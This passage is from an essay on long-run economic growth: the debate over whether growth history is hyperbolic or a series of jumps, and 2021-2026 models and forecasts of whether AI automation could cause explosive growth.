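The hyperbolic account has a harder time explaining where growth took off. If more people produce more ideas, it is odd that the Industrial Revolution began in Britain rather than China, which had roughly 30 times as many people. Kremer had anticipated part of this objection. Ideas cross borders, so his equation applies to the world as a whole, and a country like Belgium can be rich without having invented much. He also allowed people to invent more as they get richer, which could explain why poor, populous countries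 invented little. But then whatever made Britain rich would be much of the explanation for why the Industrial Revolution began there. Garfinkel cited the economist Daron Acemoglu, who argues that theories based on scale cannot explain where or when modern growth started.

One commenter replied that Roodman's model has enough randomness to account for the gap between Europe and China. The commenter guessed that the date of an industrial revolution, as seen from the year 1000, is uncertain by 500 to 1,000 years, so it would not be very surprising for Europe to industrialize a few centuries before China. Garfinkel doubted that China was close behind. He cited estimates that China's industrial sector shrank by half between 1600 and 1840 and that income per person fell by about a quarter, even as crops from the Americas fed a population boom.

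His other examples concern barriers to growth. South Korea's growth rate may have been about ten times North Korea's for much of their history, which suggests that institutions alone can hold a country back. Similar barriers might once have held back every country. Limited energy could be another barrier. Before fossil fuels, people got most of their energy from plants, by eating them, feeding them to animals or burning them, and they couldn't transmit a waterwheel's power to another town.

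Christiano objected that growth sped up before fossil fuels could have caused it. Garfinkel agreed that coal mattered little until the 19th century. In Allen's account, trade started the boom and coal helped turn it into lasting growth. That earlier boom was most of what Christiano wanted to forecast.

Christiano had a more general objection to Garfinkel's list of differences between farming and industrial economies, which included education, finance, transport, attitudes to commerce and organised research. He argued that if many separate causes drive growth and each changes at its own pace, growth should speed up smoothly. A sudden jump needs a reason for them all to change together. Garfinkel replied that one can believe they changed together without knowing why, and that historians do draw causal links between them, though never very satisfying ones. Christiano seems right that the length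 of the list adds nothing to the case for a sudden change. That case rests on the historical evidence that the changes coincided.

Roodman thought Garfinkel read Kremer too narrowly. Economists usually count institutions and culture as part of technology, and more people may mean more societies trying different arrangements. Garfinkel doubted that institutions accumulate the way inventions do. In a deliberately unfair test, he imagined the hunter-gatherers of 10,000 BC with today's population on a larger Earth. A version of Kremer's theory implies that they would soon out-innovate the modern world.

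### Kremer's isolated regions

The best evidence for a link between population and invention that doesn't rely on world totals comes from a natural experiment. Around 10,000 BC, rising seas nearly ended contact between the Old World, the Americas, mainland Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island. Kremer reasoned that regions with more land began with more people and should have developed technology faster. By 1500, the four regions that still had inhabitants ranked in the same order by technology as by land area. If land made no difference, the chance of that order would be 1 in 24, or 1 in 120 if Flinders Island, whose people had died out, is counted as last.

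Kremer also calculated the population densities his model implies, choosing a pace of growth that matches the Old World.

| Region | Land, million km² | People per km² around 1500 | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | matched by design |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018 to 0.074 | 0.031 |

The model fits Australia and Tasmania well but predicts less than a sixth of the estimated population density of the Americas. It also overstates growth, implying that the Old World's population was growing at 1.4% a year in 1500 and would have become infinite around 1573. Kremer's own table shows world population growing at about 0.25% a year in that century. Kremer acknowledged both misfits and suggested that bad estimates for 10,000 BC or differences in land quality might partly explain them.

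The ranking is still some evidence that size matters, although Birchenall's objection about Eurasia's better plants and animals remains. Regions at the bottom of the ranking may also have lost technology. According to *Cultural Innovations and Demographic Change*, small isolated groups tend to lose complex skills by chance, and the Tasmanians did stop making bone tools. A group of a few thousand people may be too small to keep its technology, but this doesn't show that a population of 400 million innovates faster than one of 200 million. The ranking also doesn't favour a smooth trend over jumps, because if a jump requires an economy of a certain size, the largest region will still get there first.

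### What a history of jumps predicts

The episodic view has its own forecast, which is more extreme than Roodman's. Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000) fitted two million years of world output with a few exponential "modes". A new mode can begin as a small, fast-growing part of an economy. Suppose a sector makes up 1% of output and grows at 5% a year while the rest grows at 0.1%. Total growth is only 0.15% at first, so the sector is hard to notice in the total. After about 94 years it makes up half the economy, and total growth is above 2.5%.

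| Mode | Output doubles every | Becomes dominant |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

In this version, which Hanson preferred, the average error is 1.7%, against 10% for the best-fitting hyperbola. But this version has eight parameters, while the hyperbola has three, and Hanson states no error process of the kind Roodman asked for. Each new mode grows roughly 150 to 240 times as fast as the last. If that pattern holds once more, output will double every one to two weeks. Hanson's dates for the change, based on how long earlier modes lasted, range from 1976 to 2120. He later softened the forecast slightly in *Testing My Growth Model*, predicting that a mode in which output doubles every month or faster will arrive within about a century.

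Hanson checked the method by fitting it only to data up to 1900. A simpler version with four exponentials predicted a 35-fold rise in output by 2000, close to the actual 37-fold rise, while his preferred version predicted 22-fold. The preferred version has since overestimated growth. It implies a rate of about 5.5% a year at the crossover in 2020, the average of the farming and industrial rates, but world output grew by 2.9% in 2019.

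Roodman pointed out that a series of jumps can also lead to a singularity. Suppose every growth mode lasts nine doublings and the next is 150 times as fast. Nine doublings at 6.3 years each take 57 years, the next nine take about four and a half months, and the nine after that take less than a day. Infinitely many modes would therefore fit into a finite time, even though growth within each one is exponential. He also objected to the theory behind the model, which, taken literally, implies that the seeds of every later revolution already existed two million years ago and were growing at fixed rates. Garfinkel noted that economists do have formal models with a sudden transition, such as one in which industry overtakes farming once technology is advanced enough, though he didn't fully accept any of them.

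Extrapolating from so few transitions is a stretch. Brian Holtz, commenting on a later post about phase transitions, asked why two of them should be the start of a series that follows a simple formula. Ege Erdil replied that nobody can assume the present growth rate will last forever either, and that any forecast needs some model of how often such changes happen. On the episodic view, Garfinkel gives a better than even chance of another jump. His forecast is more cautious than Hanson's because it gives no date or speed, so even a jump in the year 3000 would fulfil it.

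Roodman was open to the episodic view and gave significant weight to the possibility that all the jumps are in the past. He still thought a forecaster should mix a little of the hyperbolic model into a conventional forecast, because even a small chance of explosive growth greatly raises the odds of extreme outcomes. Others who looked at the exchange did not settle the question either. AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends* (2020) reports that a very crude plot put the Industrial Revolution almost exactly on trend, but takes no position. Holden Karnofsky, Roodman's colleague at Open Philanthropy, judged in *A note on historical economic growth* that past data are a reasonable but ambiguous fit with accelerating growth. Davidson later gave some weight to an "ignorance perspective" that relies on neither kind of detailed model, as described in Coefficient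 Giving's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*.

Christiano's conclusion from the historical record was only "maybe, maybe not", and he said it would stay the same even if he changed his mind on every point he and Garfinkel disputed. The conclusion still mattered to him because many people start from a strong presumption that the future will resemble the recent past, and he thought the record was enough to overturn that presumption. He looked at what was happening in technology to judge whether growth would accelerate.

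## How forecasts of explosive growth came to rest on automation, 2021 to 2026

### Correcting Roodman's dates

In 2021 Tom Davidson studied whether explosive growth, which he defined as gross world product growing by more than 30% a year, could happen before 2100. He began with Roodman's model, which starts from too high a growth rate. Its median prediction for 2020 was 7%, but the world economy had been growing at about 3.5% a year for two decades, and the richest economies at about 2%.

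The error has a large effect on the forecast, because a hyperbolic model spends most of its time at low growth rates. Since 1/g falls by B each year, growth takes this long to rise from g to 30%:

years = (1/B) × (1/g − 1/0.30)

The table uses Roodman's B of 0.55 and compares the results with the median dates from Davidson's simulations.

| Growth in 2020 | Years to 30% growth | Date from the formula | Simulated date |
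|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 20 | 2040 | 2043 |
| 3.5% | 46 | 2066 | about 2075 |
| 2% | 85 | 2105 | 2110 or later |

If growth starts at 2%, it takes 65 of the 85 years to reach 7%. In Roodman's model, that slow period is already over.

The 3.5% row is the fairest comparison, because the model describes world output and 2% is a figure for rich countries. Davidson trusted the adjusted versions more than the original as forecasts from past statistics alone, but he did not claim that his adjustments made the model better. If recent decades have been unusually slow, the adjusted dates are too late.

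Some people had used Roodman's curve to predict when transformative AI would arrive. They reasoned that 30% growth was coming soon and that only AI could cause it, so AI must be coming soon. Davidson thought this was unreliable, partly because the model's predicted date for 30% growth had been moving later for decades. The curve also assumes that extra output still leads to extra people. AI might restore something like that link, but the curve can't be used to predict when, because it assumes the link already holds.

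An AI-driven acceleration could also run at a very different pace. People can copy an AI system but not a researcher, and nobody knows how many resources an AI worker would need compared with a human. People may refuse to hand some tasks over to AI.

### How AI could restore the old feedback

Davidson's full report, which Coefficient Giving (then called Open Philanthropy) published in June 2021, relies much more on economic theory than on a fitted curve. Its central concept is the accumulable input, a factor of production whose stock rises when output rises. Capital is accumulable because people reinvest some of what they produce in new machines. Labour was accumulable too when higher output led to more people, and so to more ideas. The demographic transition, which Davidson dates from about 1880, ended that pattern.

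A simple production function shows when feedback of this kind makes growth accelerate. Suppose output depends on one accumulable input, X, so that Y = X^a, and people invest a fixed share s of output in making more X. Then X grows at the rate s·X^(a−1), and output grows at

g = a·s·Y^(1 − 1/a)

This is the growth equation with B = 1 − 1/a. Growth slows as the economy gets larger if a is below 1, is exponential if a is 1, and is hyperbolic if a is above 1. With several accumulable inputs, a is the sum of their exponents, called the returns to accumulable inputs. If this sum is above 1, doubling all of them more than doubles output.

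A more realistic function has capital K, labour L and technology T:

Y = T·K^(1/3)·L^(2/3)

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026), new ideas get harder to find, as in one version of Kremer's model. The paper uses an earlier estimate that research effort must grow by 3% for the stock of ideas to grow by 1%. In this example, that makes T proportional to the cube root of all the research done so far.

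| Inputs that rise with output | Returns | What happens to growth |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | 1/3 | fades without outside help |
| Capital and research | 2/3 | fades unless the population grows |
| Capital, research and labour | 4/3 | accelerates, with B = 0.25 |

The middle row resembles the world since the demographic transition. In this example, long-run output growth is twice population growth, so a population growing at 1% a year sustains 2% growth in output. If the population stops growing, output growth eventually stops too. Davidson thought it about 75% likely that population growth ultimately explains the steady rise in incomes in modern times. He therefore expected growth to slow over the 21st century unless there was a breakthrough in AI.

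If AI systems can do every human job at lower cost, firms can invest output in more AI workers. This makes labour accumulable again and puts the economy in the bottom row. Returns above 1 guarantee that growth accelerates but don't determine how quickly. Here B is 0.25, less than half of Roodman's estimate.

Davidson reached a similar result using models that economists had built to explain the steady growth since 1900. He changed one assumption, letting capital replace labour much more easily, and the models then typically predicted explosive growth. His case therefore depends less on ancient population figures than Roodman's did.

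### What Davidson kept from the historical argument

Davidson accepted that the ancient data are too uncertain to settle Garfinkel's dispute with Roodman. He noted that most papers on very long-run growth emphasise a structural change around the Industrial Revolution. He counted Kremer's comparison of isolated regions as evidence for gradual acceleration, and the Roodman model's failure to predict the Industrial Revolution as evidence for a step change. He concluded that feedback between people and ideas probably played an important part, alongside important structural changes.

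His "ignorance perspective" is that growth has increased a great deal over history and nobody fully understands why, so about 120 years of steady growth in the richest countries is too little evidence to rule out another increase. This argument works under either account of the past, but it gives no date for the next increase and provides little basis for estimating its size.

Davidson put the chance of explosive growth this century above 10%, the product of two estimates. He gave a chance above 30% that AI would arrive in time that was advanced enough to greatly speed up automation across a very wide range of tasks, including research and the production of goods. He put the chance that such AI would then produce explosive growth above one-third. In 2021 he saw no sign of explosive growth in economic data, and took this as a reason to doubt that it would happen within about 20 years.

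The economists in the survey Davidson consulted were far more confident that growth would stay ordinary. All of them thought it at least 90% likely that output per person would grow by less than 5% a year on average up to 2100. Davidson discounted this somewhat because the survey had shown them growth data only for the 20th century and had not mentioned advanced AI.

Holden Karnofsky, who had prompted Davidson's investigation, wrote in *A note on historical economic growth* that if Garfinkel was right, he would have to give up Roodman's extrapolation and would use Hanson's sequence of growth modes instead. That would still suggest a dramatic acceleration this century, although the economy might not reach fundamental limits until the 22nd. He thought the theoretical case for AI-driven growth would still stand without support from the past, but would be somewhat weaker.

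Karnofsky also wanted to answer people who demand exceptionally strong evidence for transformative AI because it would break a pattern of constant growth. Either account of history is enough to answer them, since growth isn't constant in either. But he admitted that his case would be weaker if it relied on growth modes alone.

### Tasks that resist automation

An economy could automate almost everything and still grow slowly if the remaining tasks are essential. Davidson discussed a 2017 model by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones in which one such task can prevent explosive growth. He thought people might eventually automate or work around every essential task, but he called the objection partly convincing. Charles Jones has since developed the objection with Christopher Tonetti.

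Their key parameter is the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If σ is below 1, every task is essential. At σ = 1/2, production resembles a journey in stages. If a flight takes a third of the travel time, making it instantaneous still leaves the other two-thirds, so a traveller can make only 1.5 times as many journeys. Jones and Tonetti call the slow stages "weak links".

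More generally, suppose tasks that account for a share s of the economy's costs become infinitely productive. Output is then multiplied by

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3. At that value, making software, about 2% of the US economy, infinitely productive would raise output by less than 1%. Automating half of all labour, worth about a third of output, would raise output by less than a fifth. The result is very sensitive to σ. Automating the same labour would raise output by 50% if σ were 0.5, and would more than triple it if σ were 0.75.

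This formula holds the output of the remaining tasks fixed, so it ignores any gain from moving displaced workers and machines into those tasks. If all of them could move without loss, the gain at σ = 0.3 would be nearer 80%. That would still be a one-off increase, because faster long-run growth requires people to keep automating more tasks.

Past growth also seems to have depended on automating new tasks. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if US businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, while machines kept improving at the tasks already automated, at least 87% of later productivity growth would not have happened.

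They then let automation speed up research, which leads to better machines and more automation. In one version, machines keep improving relative to workers at the average rate for US private business, 3.6 percentage points a year. Growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are just 13% higher than under constant growth. For about 75 years, it makes almost no difference whether people eventually automate every task or leave 3% to workers.

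In the other version, all machines improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry, 9.5 percentage points a year faster than workers. Growth approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always require people. But the simulation starts with 4.2% growth, when the actual rate was about 2%. As with Roodman's model, the early dates partly reflect a starting rate the economy never reached.

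The slow version is closer to an explosion than its forecast for 2075 suggests. Jones and Tonetti summarise the strength of the feedback in a number Φ, and growth explodes if Φ is above 1. They calculate 0.95 for private business and 2.06 for computers. Below 1, growth in income per person eventually settles at

Φ·n / (1 − Φ)

where n is population growth. With Φ = 0.95 and n = 1%, the long-run rate is 19% a year, though the economy takes a very long time to get there. If Φ were 0.90, it would be 9%. And if the population stopped growing, which the United Nations expects to happen in the 2080s, the same formula would give zero. The long-run forecast therefore depends heavily on two uncertain numbers.

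The historical measurements are uncertain too. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and estimate when businesses had automated them, which they call a "heroic measurement". When they halved the rate of automation, the measured advantage of machines in private business fell from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. Their numbers show how weak links can slow growth but are only a rough guide to how long the delay will last.

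They also labelled the March 2026 draft preliminary, and the numbers seem to have changed since. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post written in July after a talk by Jones, reports that growth in Jones's fastest scenario reaches 13% by 2040. The blogger expects at least 30% by then, mainly because of earlier automation. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones argues that people must automate the vast majority of weak links before growth accelerates. He points out that people still have to decide which matrices to invert, even though computers can invert them very quickly.

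### Models with a faster explosion

Davidson also returned to the question with three economists in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), which models research as a network where progress in one field makes research in others more productive. Higher output also funds more research. In the model, growth explodes if these two kinds of feedback together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

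They calibrated a simple simulation to recent trends in AI. When they fully automated software research and automated 5% of research elsewhere, the model reached a singularity within six years. They also found that bottlenecks do not prevent the explosion if automation advances fast enough.

This is compatible with the theory of weak links, because Jones and Tonetti also get explosive growth once every task is automated. The two papers differ mostly over which history is the better guide to the speed of automation. Jones and Tonetti rely on decades of automation across American industry, while Davidson and his co-authors rely on recent progress in AI. A forecast of six years depends on recent AI trends also holding well beyond software, where there is less evidence for them.

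Economists also disagree about whether automating research alone would be enough to cause explosive growth. Karnofsky thought it would be, even if people still produced the goods. Trammell and Korinek, who reviewed the economic literature on AI and growth, find that automating production, so that machines can make more machines, would dramatically raise growth in a wide range of models. In their view, automating research would speed up the change but might not cause it by itself.

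The research group Epoch AI has examined limits on both research and production. Researchers usually judge whether automated AI research would accelerate explosively by comparing the historical growth rates of algorithm quality and the research effort behind it. If algorithm quality has grown faster, each gain should produce an even larger one once AI does the research. But Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that progress could be slower than this suggests, because some work has to wait for earlier results. A laboratory with ten times as many AI researchers may therefore not progress ten times as fast.

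Epoch AI's model of the wider economy, described in *GATE* (2025), includes both weak links between tasks and inputs that people cannot accumulate. It assumes that the degree to which AI and human work complement each other is fixed, although it is likely to change over time. The model also leaves out rules that could reserve some jobs for people, such as those of lawyers and judges, and this omission probably makes its growth forecasts too high.

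### When AI might arrive and what economists expect

Forecasts of when sufficiently advanced AI will arrive have changed a great deal since 2021. The evaluation organisation METR estimated in 2026 that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the speed-up. On this basis, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) concluded in November that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. It defines that milestone roughly as the point where a company would rather lose all its human researchers than all its AI systems. It also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

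A panel polled in April and May 2026 expected a much longer wait. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* asked when AI would outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens within the century, the median expert said 2050. The median among superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, was 2047. The panel answered before METR's estimate and was asked about far more occupations than AI research.

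Neither milestone quite matches Davidson's condition, which includes physical production. Even so, his estimate of a more than 30% chance of such AI by 2100 now looks low. If that chance were 80%, and the chance of explosive growth given such AI stayed at his one-third, the chance of explosive growth this century would be about 27%. Most of the remaining doubt would then be about what happens to the economy after the AI arrives.

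Economists are much more sceptical than Davidson on this point. Between October 2025 and February 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed 69 leading economists about the United States. They gave a 14% chance to a scenario of rapid progress by 2030, in which AI outperforms all software engineers, matches highly competent chief executives, and controls robots that do nearly all household and industrial tasks faster than people. This comes close to the AI Davidson had in mind, but the economists' median forecast for US growth by 2050 in that scenario was only 3.5% a year, with an 80% range from 1% to 7%. Their median forecast without assuming rapid progress was 2.5%.

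The survey's range ends at 7%, which suggests the economists saw little chance of 30% growth worldwide, though the survey didn't test this directly. They mentioned obstacles such as shortages of energy and chips, the years it takes to build power plants and factories, and slow adoption by businesses. Some also thought growth might fall if large numbers of people left the workforce or society became unstable. Those expecting the fastest growth thought scientific breakthroughs would outweigh such problems.

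Several economists also doubted that a developed economy could sustain double-digit growth, because none ever has. Davidson had answered a similar objection in 2021 by arguing that world growth had reached unprecedented rates before, at about 0.3% a year around 1400 and about 3% in the early 20th century. The 1400 figure depends on the weak data that Garfinkel criticised, but the later rise does not, and it happened whether or not growth had been speeding up since the start of farming.
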